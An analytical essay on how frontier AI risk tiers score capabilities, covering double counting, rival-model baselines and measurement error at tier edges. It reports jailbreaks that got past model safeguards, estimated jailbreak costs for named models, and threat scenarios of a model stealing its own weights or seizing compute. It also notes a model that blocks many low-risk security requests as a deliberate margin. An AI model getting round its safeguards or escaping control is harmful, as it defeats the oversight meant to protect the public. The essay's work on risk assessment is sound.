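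The nearest thing to a rule on counting a capability twice is a clause in OpenAI's definition of autonomous replication, one of its research categories. The category covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit illegal acts that cause severe harm, but only if it can do all this "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". A model that pays for its own servers by hacking bank accounts would presumably fall under cybersecurity instead.

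The clause prevents overlap, but it may exclude too much. A model trying to survive outside its developer's control would probably need to hack, so few realistic cases would be left in the category. In the policy that METR quotes, the developer Magic instead includes hacking in its replication threshold, which describes a model that keeps itself running through cybercrime and uses the proceeds to make copies of itself. Adding a cyber score to a replication score would therefore count hacking twice under Magic's definition, but not under OpenAI's, which excludes it.

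Companies also differ on automated AI research. Amazon gives it a separate threshold, largely because it could speed up the development of models with dangerous biological and cyber abilities. A regulator who added up Amazon's areas could therefore count the same future cyberattack under both research and cybersecurity. Meta's earlier framework instead treated automated research as an "enabling" capability to consider when testing for other dangers, so it affected the result only by making another danger worse. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* also covers loss of control, so autonomy could now matter in more than one of its areas.

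People who design risk scores for AI agents have dealt with overlap more directly, though their scores are for individual agents and don't set model tiers. *KYA* (2026) describes a score that adds up several factors. For data sensitivity, it counts only the highest level, so an agent handling internal, confidential and medical data "does not triple-count". For security powers, it adds the contributions, up to a cap of 60, because having several is materially worse than having one. The paper's example is an agent with both code execution and access to a shell, a program that runs typed commands. But an agent with shell access can usually run code through it, so adding the two powers probably counts some of the danger twice.

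*Recursive Governance* (2026) shows how easily a definition can introduce double counting. It gives agents in finance an impact score from 1 to 10 and an autonomy score from 1 to 5. The benchmark for an impact of 10 is an agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. The highest autonomy score is for an agent whose individual actions no human reviews. The lack of human review raises both scores, so any formula in which both increase the total would count it twice. Impact could instead depend only on which system the agent can change, leaving human approval to the autonomy score.

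A published security formula has a less obvious version of the problem. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) uses it to rate threats to a system that lets AI agents make payments:

Score = ((base severity + agent factors) / 2) × threat maturity × remaining exposure

Base severity comes from CVSS, a standard scale for software flaws, and one of the ten agent factors is autonomy of action. CVSS already gives a higher score to an attack that needs no action from a user. If an attack needs none because an agent approves payments by itself, the agent's autonomy could raise both the base severity and the agent factor score. Averaging the two halves the effect of the overlap but doesn't remove it.

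### Counting only the excess

The excess-only rule follows from how expected harm works. If the base tier already includes the harm expected from a capability at some level, a model with more of that capability adds only the difference:

Added harm = E[H at the measured level] − E[H at the assumed level]

Both terms must describe the same model in every other respect. In the earlier invented cyber case, a skilled and autonomous model led to 3,000 attacks a year. Of these, 4% succeeded and did $1 million of damage each, for a total of $120 million. Suppose the base tier assumes this case. A model that enabled 5,000 attacks at the same success rate would cause $200 million of harm, so its extra autonomy adds $80 million. If the evaluators instead used the 2% success rate that attackers had without AI, they would calculate only $40 million of added harm, because they would miss the interaction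 between autonomy and skill.

Most schemes can't estimate harm in dollars, but the same rule works with points:

S = B + max(0, a − a₀)

B is the base score, a is the value of the model's measured capability, and a₀ is the value the base already assumes for that capability. Suppose tier 2 runs from 100 to 199 points and tier 3 starts at 200. The base score is 150, of which 60 points reflect the ability to work alone on four-hour tasks. Model A has exactly that ability. Model B can work alone for much longer, so its autonomy is worth 120 points.

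| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Count autonomy in full | 150 + 60 = 210, tier 3 | 150 + 120 = 270, tier 3 |
| Exclude autonomy entirely | 150, tier 2 | 150, tier 2 |
| Count only the excess | 150 + 0 = 150, tier 2 | 150 + 60 = 210, tier 3 |

Only the excess-only rule puts models A and B in different tiers. Full counting moves model A into tier 3 for an ability its base score already includes, while full exclusion keeps model B in tier 2 even though its autonomy is worth twice what the tier assumes.

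The formula never subtracts points. A model whose autonomy is worth only 20 would keep its 150 points, although a strict comparison of expected harm would give it 110. This is reasonable because a low score may only mean that testers failed to draw out the model's full ability. If a model clearly lacks something its tier's definition requires, evaluators should check whether it belongs in that tier.

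Double counting is more serious when each tier represents a multiple of the expected harm of the tier below. If that multiple is ten, placing a model one tier too high overstates its expected harm about tenfold.

### Proportion

The first argument for exclusion is that safeguards should be proportionate to expected harm. Koessler and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires risk measures for models with systemic risk to be proportionate and to take account of how severe and probable the risks are. Full counting is disproportionate because it gives model A the safeguards for 210 points of risk when the model presents 150.

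Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced as Astra neared the Critical threshold has a computing overhead of about 20%. A developer may accept this overhead for a model that needs the monitoring, but adding extra safeguards because of a scoring mistake uses money and staff that could go towards a danger with weaker protections.

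A safety margin is a better precaution against uncertain tests than double counting. The developer can state the margin openly and apply it to every capability, making it larger where the tests are less reliable. Double counting adds caution only where a scheme happens to list the same ability twice. In the example, autonomy gets 60 extra points and biology gets none, even if the biology tests are much less reliable.

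Proportion doesn't justify excluding a capability entirely, though, because a base tier may assume only the minimum level of it. The Google DeepMind policy that METR quotes defines each of the company's thresholds as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model needs to cause severe harm in a particular way. A model that has just reached the minimum and one far beyond it both meet that definition. If evaluators excluded those capabilities entirely, they would treat the two models as equally dangerous. Under the excess-only rule, evaluators count only the capability above the minimum.

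Tiers based on compute, such as the EU's, are harder to fit into the argument because they assume no particular level of autonomy or skill in biology. At most, they assume the average across the models in the tier. Suppose autonomy is worth 60 points on average but ranges from 0 to 120. Subtracting 60 from every model's score would be too generous to a model trained mainly for long independent work. The average would also change whenever a company released a new model.

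A compute threshold is better understood as a first filter than as an estimate of harm. Because a filter adds no points, evaluators have nothing to subtract and should count the model's capabilities in full. Similar reasoning may apply to thresholds within company frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), companies typically use two types of threshold in sequence, beginning with one for enabling capabilities. If crossing that threshold only leads to more assessment, a company can consider the capability again at the next step without double counting.

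An official can still count compute more than once when weighing it alongside other evidence. The European Commission's criteria for designating a model include its number of parameters, the size of its training data and its training compute. A model with many parameters and a lot of training data will also have high training compute, so these aren't three independent warnings. The Act doesn't tell the Commission to add the criteria up, which limits the problem.

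### Comparability

The case for exclusion also depends on comparability, meaning that equally dangerous models should be in the same tier. Suppose a model that needs a person to direct it has 150 points, all from exceptional hacking skill, and is as dangerous as model A. Full counting would leave this model in tier 2 and put model A in tier 3, only because the scheme has a separate entry for autonomy and none for exceptional skill.

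But a capability that can cause two distinct harms should count towards both. OpenAI considers safeguards against malicious users separately from safeguards against a misaligned model, which does harm autonomously. OpenAI might argue that a misaligned model is safe because it can't carry out tasks autonomously, but that argument hardly applies to a model rated High because it automates whole cyber operations. The model's autonomy makes attackers more dangerous and also removes a reason to trust the model when nobody is attacking. OpenAI therefore requires misuse safeguards before a High cyber model is released externally and misalignment safeguards before it is used internally at large scale.

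A capability the base tier assumes can count again for a different harm without being double counted. Suppose autonomy adds 60 points of risk through cyberattacks and 40 through loss of control. If the base score already includes the 60, evaluators should add only the 40. This is easier in a scheme that scores each harm separately, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, because it never adds the autonomy in its cyber tiers to the autonomy in its loss-of-control tiers.

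However, separate headings can cover the same harms. METR's early draft illustrates its cyber tier with six scenarios. Four describe harms such as a destructive worm and a ransomware campaign. In the other two, a model steals its own weights and a model breaks into computing clusters to get more processing power for itself. Most people would call these two loss of control, yet they are part of the reason for the cyber tier. An evaluator who assumed that the cyber tier covered only misuse would count them again under loss of control.

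The draft's tier for automated AI research has a similar overlap. In one of its scenarios, malicious users with limited resources train new models for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the tier may already include some of the harm that METR also considers under those headings. Evaluators need to compare the scenarios behind two tiers to tell whether a capability contributes to different harms.

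### Traits that every model in a tier shares

Another argument against counting a capability again is that one shared by every model in a tier can't help rank them. Suppose three models in tier 2 have base scores of 120, 150 and 190, each already including the same level of autonomy. Adding 60 points for autonomy gives 180, 210 and 250. The order and the gaps stay the same, but two of the models are now in tier 3. Adding the points has the same effect as lowering the tier 3 threshold from 200 to 140. If the people running the scheme think the threshold should be lower, they should lower it openly and explain why.

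*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, gives a reason to keep recording traits that models share. OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels in 2025. The commentary accepts that every decent model was going to be at least Medium, but argues that the lower levels still helped people compare models on a scale from 0 to 4. It was useful to say how far apart two models were even when both were at the same level, one just above Medium and the other close to High.

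That is a good argument for measuring how much of a shared ability each model has, but it doesn't justify giving every model the same extra points. The excess-only rule requires the finer measurements anyway, because it depends on how far a model is above the assumed level.

The ranking argument is the weakest part of the case for exclusion, since tiers exist mainly to set safeguards. If every model in tier 2 learned to work alone for days, that ability wouldn't help rank them, but all of them would be more dangerous than the tier assumed. The excess-only rule would correctly raise all their scores.

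### Safeguards that were never built for the capability

A tier can assume a capability but lack safeguards that address it. For example, tier 2 might require staff to review suspicious accounts once a day. The tier's harm estimate might include autonomy on four-hour tasks, while the daily review comes from an older policy for chatbots. Model A could then finish an attack before anyone looked at the account. Its safeguards would be inadequate even though its score of 150 was correct.

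Raising model A to tier 3 could help only if the tier 3 safeguards include faster monitoring. Adding faster monitoring to tier 2 would be more sensible, because every model in that tier has the same ability. OpenAI does something like this when a High or Critical model is able or inclined to undermine its safeguards. The case for the model's safeguards must then be robust to that ability, but the model stays at the same level. If a developer can't add the missing safeguard quickly, it should apply the stricter tier's protections in the meantime.

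Evaluators should check separately whether the base score includes a capability and whether the tier's safeguards work against it, because a developer can show the first without showing that the model is safe to release.

### Claims that everything was already counted

An exclusion rule gives developers a reason to claim that their tiers assumed more than they did. Vague definitions make this easier. If a tier covers "automated attacks", a developer could say after testing that it had always meant the term to include week-long operations, and outsiders would have little evidence to the contrary.

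Under an older version of Anthropic's policy, outsiders would have had particular trouble checking a claim that the base tier already assumed a capability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that Anthropic had not explained how it defined its thresholds. The company kept a list of specific chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities that would lead to stronger safeguards, but shared it only with selected organisations. There can be good security reasons for that, but a developer that relies on a private list to exclude a capability should let a regulator or independent assessor read it.

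Excluding a risk because it has already been counted can be wrong even when nobody is trying to avoid stricter rules. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) estimates how far AI could replace human work, using AI models to rate the risk of automating each activity. Human management experts rated the risk 0.35 higher. The study didn't raise the AI ratings to match, because its formula already reduced the automation score for risky work, and a further correction would "penalize the AI twice for the same risk". That choice could matter a lot for some activities. For example, an average rating of 3.25 rounds to 3, but adding 0.35 gives 3.6, which rounds to 4 and caps the automation score at 0.3.

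Leaving the correction out makes sense if the experts' extra caution came from the same concerns that the formula's penalty was meant to represent. But if the experts had noticed dangers that the AI raters missed, leaving it out discarded useful information. A developer could also discard useful information by treating a worrying test result as part of what its tier assumed when it was evidence of something new.

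The burden of proof should therefore be on the developer. Evaluators should subtract only the capability level recorded in the tier definition before testing, and should count a capability in full if no level was recorded. This will sometimes make a tier too strict, but the developer can prevent that by writing better definitions.

### Double counting in criminal sentencing

Criminal law has long dealt with the same problem. Under section 46(3) of the German Criminal Code, a sentencing judge may not take into account circumstances that are already elements of the offence. Force or the threat of it is part of the definition of robbery, so the judge can't give a robber a longer sentence simply for using force. The judge can consider unusual brutality, because that goes beyond what the offence requires. In practice this is close to an excess-only rule.

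The German approach could be applied to a definition in California's SB 53. In the text that METR quotes, one form of catastrophic risk involves a model carrying out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. The lack of oversight is part of the definition, just as force is part of the definition of robbery. A regulator following the German approach wouldn't treat such an attack as worse merely because nobody was supervising the model, but could consider how long the model had operated alone.

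The comparison with German sentencing fails in two ways. A German judge decides how much punishment a person deserves for a past act, and counting the same fact twice is unfair to that person. A tier is meant to prevent future harm, and a model has no comparable claim to fairness, so the objection to double counting has to be that it wastes effort and produces poor comparisons. German judges also work from offences whose elements are set out in statute and have been interpreted by courts over many years, while AI tiers are based on nothing as settled.

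The US Sentencing Guidelines are more like a points system. A federal court starts with a base offence level, adds levels for particular features of the crime, and uses the total to find a recommended sentencing range. Unless the manual contains an exception, the court adds every increase that applies, even when the same conduct triggers more than one. The drafters wrote exceptions where they saw an overlap. For example, a court normally adds two levels for abusing a position of trust, but not if the base level or another increase already includes that abuse.

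The American default would be simpler for AI evaluators, who could count everything except the overlaps on a list. But it works only if the drafters have looked for overlaps carefully. The commission that wrote the guidelines used data on thousands of past sentences and has revised the manual many times. People who write AI tiers have no comparable record of harm. American judges can also impose a sentence outside the recommended range if the total seems too high, because the guidelines have been advisory since 2005. A tier with mandatory safeguards can't be adjusted this way unless the scheme allows it. The exception for abuse of trust also applies either fully or not at all, so it would work badly for model B.

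### Bank capital add-ons

Bank regulation comes closest to the formula for counting only the excess. Banks must fund themselves partly with capital, money from their owners that can absorb losses. EU law sets a minimum using standard rules, and supervisors can demand more from a bank whose risks those rules don't fully cover. Under Article 104a of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, the supervisor decides how much capital is adequate for the bank's risks and sets the add-on as that amount minus the minimum. If a bank needs €11 billion and the minimum is €8 billion, the add-on is €3 billion, because the minimum already provides the other €8 billion.

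The law also covers changes to the base. In 2024 the EU amended the directive to prepare for an "output floor", which limits how far a bank can reduce its minimum requirement by using its own risk models. The floor can raise a bank's minimum to cover risks already covered by a supervisor's add-on. The amendment requires the supervisor to review the add-on and remove any part that double counts risks the floor now fully covers. AI developers would need a similar review whenever they rewrote a base tier, because the new tier might assume a capability that previously counted as an excess.

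The analogy has limits because capital and risk are both measured in euros, and banks and supervisors have decades of data on losses, while a capability score has no such unit and the 60 points for autonomy in the example are invented. AI safeguards are also less interchangeable than capital. A euro of capital can absorb a loss on a mortgage or a bond, but a filter for biology questions doesn't stop a cyberattack. Even with a perfect calculation of the excess, a developer would know only how much risk remained and would still have to find a safeguard that worked against that particular risk.

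### What a tier definition must record

Nobody can check an exclusion without knowing what the authors of the tier assumed. For each capability that might count again, a tier definition should record:

- the harm it contributes to and the scenarios behind that judgement, including whether the model acts for an attacker or on its own
- the level assumed and the test for it, such as completing half of a set of four-hour tasks without help
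- whether that level is a minimum, an average or the most the authors expected, and which part of the definition it belongs to if there is more than one way into the tier
- how much of the base score or expected harm depends on it, and what the authors assumed about the model's other abilities when they made that estimate
- which safeguards deal with it
- the date of the assumption and the version of the test

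Published frameworks contain some of this. The August version of METR's sample (2025) lists the tiers for each risk, the protections each tier requires, how the company decides whether the risk is acceptable, and when the model may reach higher tiers. METR's early draft also justifies each tier and gives rough damage figures for several of the cyber scenarios, such as $10 billion to $100 billion for the worm. These details are enough to identify many overlaps. But METR warned in the same draft that scores on its suggested benchmarks did not map clearly to real-world harm, so an evaluator can't use the scenarios to work out how many points to subtract.

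The European code requires tiers to be measurable, which should help developers record the assumed level, but a developer could meet this requirement without explaining how much each capability contributed to the tier.

A scoring formula isn't a sufficient record without the reasoning behind the scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes one developer that scores each hazard from 1 to 64. The developer multiplies how often the hazard occurs by two sums. One adds scores for its duration and speed of onset, and the other adds scores for how easily people can detect and predict it. The reviewers couldn't tell how the developer arrived at the component scores. Autonomy could make a hazard more frequent, faster and harder to detect, so it might raise all three parts of the formula. That would be right if each part represented a separate effect on harm, but an outsider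 would need the developer's reasoning to know.

Few developers could currently defend a number like 60 out of 150, but they can record the assumed level in words or as a test result. An evaluator could then see that model B exceeds the assumed level of autonomy and model A does not, and could ask experts to judge how much the excess matters. The developer would have to write the record before testing either model, because afterwards it would know which assumption kept its model in the lower tier.

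## When other tools can already do the same

Evaluators may also discount a capability that people can get elsewhere, because they think the harm would happen without the model. This differs from avoiding double counting, since the base tier may not have assumed the capability.

Model B in the earlier example had 210 points, of which 120 came from its ability to work alone. If a free tool gives attackers autonomy worth 40 points, model B's autonomy adds only 80 points beyond that, so its total falls to 170 and it moves from tier 3 to tier 2. If the free tool improves until it matches model B's autonomy, the total falls to 90, below the bottom of tier 2, even though model B's own capabilities haven't changed.

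### Fixed and moving baselines

A fixed baseline compares a model with the tools people had on a stated date. A moving baseline compares it with the tools they have when evaluators do the assessment. If a is what people can do with the model and b is what they can do without it, the uplift U is

Fixed: U = a − b(stated date)

Moving: U = a − b(date of assessment)

In the earlier hypothetical trial of 100 novices, the uplift was 15 percentage points over a search engine but 3 over a free rival model. If the baseline is fixed at a stated date before the rival's release, the uplift stays at 15 points. With a moving baseline, it falls to 3 once the rival is released.

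In its draft severity scale for jailbreaks, Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If a jailbreak had led a model to discover the flaw that month, that would have been a severe finding, because Anthropic assumes no other tool or model could find it then. If a jailbreak leads a present-day model to do the same thing, the capability gain and the whole rating drop to zero, because the flaw is now well known and every scanner detects it.

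The zero is a fair rating of the jailbreak's output, but it would be a poor basis for setting the model's tier. A model that could discover Log4Shell before anyone reported it could probably discover other unknown flaws of similar difficulty. A present-day model that describes Log4Shell may only be repeating what it read in training. To tell the two apart, evaluators have to test them on flaws they can't have read about.

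The baseline for the Frontier Model Forum's draft scale also changes over time. Tom's Hardware reports that a score of zero in 2026 probably won't mean the same as a zero in 2028. It gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic. Attackers can already buy that service on black-market sites or use a model with weaker safeguards, so the jailbreak scores zero for capability gain unless it produces a better attack than they could get elsewhere. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that the company should deal with it through its ordinary policies and standard security ratings.

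Scores measured against a changing baseline should therefore be dated. If the average rating fell between 2026 and 2028, the cause could be better safeguards or better tools already available to attackers.

### What the published rules compare a model with

OpenAI uses a baseline to decide which dangers to track at all. A danger must be "net new", meaning that people can't currently bring about the outcome with existing tools and resources ("e.g., available as of 2021") without frontier AI. The outcome can be new because of its scale, its cost or who could cause it. A weapon that only government laboratories can make today would still count as net new if a model let an amateur make it.

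OpenAI's comparison excludes frontier AI, so the existence of rival AI models doesn't weaken the case for tracking a danger. It is less clear how firmly the comparison date is fixed. OpenAI writes "currently" and offers 2021 only as an example, so it could move the date without changing the criterion.

*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects to the requirement that a danger meet every one of OpenAI's criteria, including "net new", before the framework applies. The framework can therefore exclude a danger that older tools already make possible, however severe it is. The "net new" criterion's wording on scale, cost and actor reduces this problem, since a capable model will usually make an old attack cheaper or easier.

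OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry has a fixed baseline of unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI kept that year in the risk tiers of its Frontier Governance Framework, but its middle tier for cyber offence has no date. A model belongs in that tier if it gives small organisations substantial uplift by removing "existing bottlenecks" to scaling cyber operations. If another company's model has already removed a bottleneck, a developer could argue that its own model removes nothing. The same model might then count as an advance in biology or chemistry but not in cyber offence, only because one definition has a date.

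Under California's SB 53, the risk from information a model produces doesn't count as catastrophic risk if the public can get that information in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). The exclusion expands as more information becomes public, but information available only from a rival's chatbot doesn't qualify. The exclusion covers only information, so it wouldn't help a developer whose model carries out an attack itself. A website that copies a model's answers is a harder case, because the website is arguably a public source other than a foundation model.

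The European code instead compares a new model with a reference model. A company that signs the code can skip independent outside evaluation of a particular risk if its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk. The reference model must have been on the market before the code's publication or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and it must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be at most negligibly higher than the reference model's.

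A careless rival's dangerous model can't be a reference under these rules, because someone must have reason to think the reference model's risk is acceptable. METR's template uses existing models for the opposite purpose, so a new model falls in the tier if it matches one of the template's three biology reference models.

The EU's AI Act also compares models with each other, and a model that matches the most advanced ones falls in the Act's upper level. A developer that says its model is no better than the leading ones therefore gives the Commission a reason to regulate it.

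| Rule | What a model is compared with | Effect of a comparable rival model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's "net new" criterion | Older tools, without frontier AI | None |
| OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry | The tools of 2021 | None |
| California's SB 53 | Public information from sources other than foundation models | None |
| European code, "similarly safe or safer" | A reference model with acceptable risk | Can reduce duties if the rival qualifies as a reference |
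| EU AI Act | The most advanced general-purpose models | Matching the leaders brings more duties |
| Anthropic's draft jailbreak scale | Tools available at the time of assessment | Can reduce the rating to zero |

### When a rival releases a comparable model

OpenAI does not factor rival models into its biology threshold, but it considers them when it judges safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them.

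A clause on "marginal risk" allows a further step. If another developer creates or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and it may lower them only if it

- judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
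- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

This clause doesn't change the model's tier, so anyone reading about a High model can still see how capable it is. That is better than lowering the tier, which would hide both the capability and the decision to guard it less.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival still allows large cuts in safeguards. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of harmful requests and a rival's blocked 50%, OpenAI could go down to 60% and still meet it. This would not add risk if the attackers OpenAI had been stopping could get equally good help from the rival, but if the rival's model were worse at the task, some of them would gain. The requirement not to increase overall risk therefore matters most, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has been met.

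The clause also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released. Outsiders can't use an unreleased system unless someone steals it, so it should count for much less than a released one.

OpenAI may yet drop or change the clause in the rewrite of its framework that Constantin reported in August 2026.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers almost nothing new. Fable belongs to the company's Mythos class, which is known for finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released it with safeguards meant to block those skills. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, Amazon found a way around the safeguards, and the government responded with export restrictions on both Fable and Mythos. Fable was unavailable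 for about three weeks.

Anthropic called the jailbreak minor. Less capable models had found the same flaws, and one of them, Kimi K2.7, has weights that anyone can download. Techzine agreed with Anthropic but acknowledged that it knew few specifics and that Anthropic had tested only a handful of models.

When Fable returned, Anthropic said it wants to block "high-uplift" searches for flaws, meaning those that turn up flaws other widely available models can't easily find. If many such models can find a flaw, Anthropic thinks it is better to let Fable find it too, so that defenders can fix it. The line between allowed and blocked requests therefore moves whenever another company releases a better model.

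The government's position is known mainly from its actions. It considered the jailbreak serious enough for export controls, and Fable later became available again worldwide. Because the White House has kept its testing framework secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials now compare a model with free alternatives, or which ones they would use. A columnist in Semafor's *View* suspects that the secrecy hides very little, because nobody yet has a mature method for certifying that a model is safe.

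Officials could have had a good reason to reject Anthropic's argument. Kimi K2.7 can produce the same few outputs, but that doesn't show it can do everything the jailbreak unlocked in Fable, because a weaker model can match a stronger one on easy tasks. Techzine repeats a claim that the National Security Agency had Mythos breaking into classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". If the jailbreak gave access to even part of that ability, matching a few outputs would have been the wrong test.

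An independent evaluator could have tested this by giving jailbroken Fable and the best downloadable models the same tasks, from easy to very hard. If Fable did no better even on the hard ones, Anthropic would be right about the uplift. The public evidence supports Anthropic's claim about the particular outputs, but doesn't show how much more an attacker could have obtained.

According to Semafor, sources told Politico that the government's reviews would cover only top-tier products from US developers and exempt lower-cost software. Under that policy, officials could delay an American model over a capability that a free foreign model already has. The delay would make sense if the American model could do much more, but otherwise it would protect very little.

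Fable returned with a larger safety margin than earlier Anthropic models had. Anthropic says it still blocks a large fraction of low-risk security requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. This hinders defenders, which is a reason to take seriously what other tools can already do.

However, Anthropic doesn't discount every capability that people can get elsewhere. It aims to block requests to write ransomware or spyware, although criminals already have both, because fulfilling such requests would help attackers far more than defenders. This limit is sensible because the availability of other tools is a good reason to allow a capability only when many people use it honestly. Refusing a capability with hardly any honest use affects few honest users, and some attackers may not bother to look elsewhere.

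### Capabilities behind another company's safeguards

Kimi K2.7 is a strong comparison because its developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. If people instead use a model through a company's own service, the company can refuse requests, close accounts and fix jailbreaks once it learns of them.

Whether a guarded capability is "available" depends on how hard it is to get past the safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)*, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held up.

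If unlocking a model's dangerous abilities costs $300, almost anyone who wants them can get them, so a realistic baseline should include them. If it costs $30,000, many amateurs couldn't afford it, but a well-funded group could. Evaluators should therefore choose the baseline to fit the attacker in the threat model. For a threshold about novices, the baseline should probably leave out a capability that costs tens of thousands of dollars to unlock, but for a threshold about states, it should include it.

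A developer should compare the help that attackers actually receive, not just the cost of a jailbreak, because a cheap jailbreak of a weak model doesn't give an attacker what a strong model could. The developer should also consider how long the access lasts, since a jailbreak that costs $300 in July may no longer work in August. Open weights should count for more in a baseline because attackers can keep using them.

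Treating guarded capabilities as fully available could also lead companies to remove the safeguards. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models behind strong safeguards. If each counts the other's model as available to attackers, both can conclude that their own safeguards prevent nothing and remove them, which would give attackers two unguarded models.

The European code avoids this in its rules on security. It exempts a model from the commitment to protect against theft if at least one model with publicly downloadable weights is more capable. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, so the exemption is reasonable if the comparison covers the abilities that matter. A model with lower overall scores could still be better at designing viruses.

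### Small increases that add up

The main objection to a moving baseline is that it can hide a large total increase in risk. Suppose each of ten releases adds 10% to the risk left by the last. If R₀ is the risk at the start, the risk after the tenth release is

R₁₀ = R₀ × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 × R₀

Suppose each release raises risk by 10% over the one before, and a scheme requires stronger safeguards when a model raises risk by 50%. On a fixed baseline, the fifth release exceeds that limit, because risk is then 61% above the starting level. On a moving baseline, which compares each release only with the previous one, no release ever exceeds it. Yet later releases add more risk than earlier ones. The tenth adds about 24% of the original risk, compared with 10% for the first.

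The ten releases could come from ten companies, none of which made a large change. A similar problem arises if two companies release equivalent models on the same day. In the earlier invented case, a model raised expected harm from $20 million to $45 million a year. Suppose either model alone would do this, and releasing both adds no more. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would leave expected harm at $45 million. On that reasoning, neither company added any harm, although together they added $25 million a year.

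Defenders of a moving baseline can reply that a frozen one makes developers apply safeguards to capabilities anyone can already get elsewhere. By 2026, even a modest model might help novices much more than the tools of 2021 did. A developer applying OpenAI's biology threshold literally could have to treat such a model as High even if people could download a better one for free. The developer would then check users' identities and refuse biologists' questions, while anyone planning an attack could use the free model. As more models passed the threshold, the tier would also become less useful for identifying the models that need the most attention.

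A frozen baseline also gets harder to measure over time. To run a new trial against the tools of 2021, researchers would have to keep the comparison group away from every tool released since, including the AI-written answers that search engines now show. They could reuse results from older trials, but those trials may have used different people and tasks.

The accumulation argument also depends on each release adding something. Ten models with the same ability don't multiply the risk by ten, or even by 2.6, because an attacker who already has one gains little from the other nine. A moving baseline works well for such copies but badly for a series of models that are each slightly better than anything available before, which is closer to how AI has developed.

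Developers can use both baselines, each for a different decision. The fixed baseline should set the tier because it shows how far total risk has risen, while the moving baseline should help developers choose safeguards within that tier, since it shows which ones would still prevent harm. OpenAI already does something close to this for biology. Its threshold uses 2021 as the reference, and it considers rivals' models only when it judges safeguards.

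The reference year will eventually need updating. Whoever updates it should publish how much risk has risen since the old date and count that rise towards the maximum increase they will accept. Otherwise, frequent updates would mean the baseline was no longer fixed. A regulator is better placed than a developer to keep this running total, because the increases come from several companies. If many small increases made the total too high, tighter safeguards on the newest model would do little about capabilities that were already available. Governments would need other defences, such as screening synthetic DNA orders or helping hospitals and utilities fix software flaws faster.

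## Continuous scores and tiers with fixed edges

The edge of a tier is the score at which its duties begin. Most test scores rise gradually, so a model may complete 49% or 51% of a set of tasks. Many duties can't be increased gradually, because a developer either publishes the weights or keeps them, and a law either applies to the model or doesn't. Whoever designs the tiers therefore has to choose where to put each edge.

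In the invented points scheme used earlier, tier 2 runs from 100 to 199 and tier 3 starts at 200. Models that score 199 and 200 get different safeguards even though they are almost the same. Models that score 200 and 290 differ much more, but they get the same safeguards because both are in tier 3. Someone who knows only that two models are in tier 3 can't tell which is more dangerous or apply the excess-only rule.

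Developers accept this loss because major safeguards take months to prepare and are hard to adopt in part. For example, a company needs a yes-or-no answer on whether it must rebuild its computer systems to protect a model's weights.

Measurement error makes fixed edges more of a problem. Evaluators have to estimate each model's true score from a limited number of tests, and near an edge a small error can put the model in the wrong tier.

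### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a mock company network called "The Last Ones". A model has to complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results for a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had finished it at all. A newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

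Suppose a tier starts at a 50% completion rate. The two versions appear to fall on opposite sides of the edge, but ten attempts are a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, estimates the range of true rates that fit a result:

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here r is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The older version's true rate could be from about 11% to 60%, and the newer version's from about 31% to 83%. Both ranges include 50%, so neither result shows which tier the model belongs in.

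The results don't even establish that the newer version is better at this task. If the nine successes were spread at random across the twenty attempts, one version would get at least three more than the other about 37% of the time. Results on a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", do suggest an improvement. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the older one had never completed it.

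More attempts would narrow the interval, but a model that kept finishing 60% of the time would need about 100 attempts before the whole interval was above 50%. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so 100 attempts could use 10 billion.

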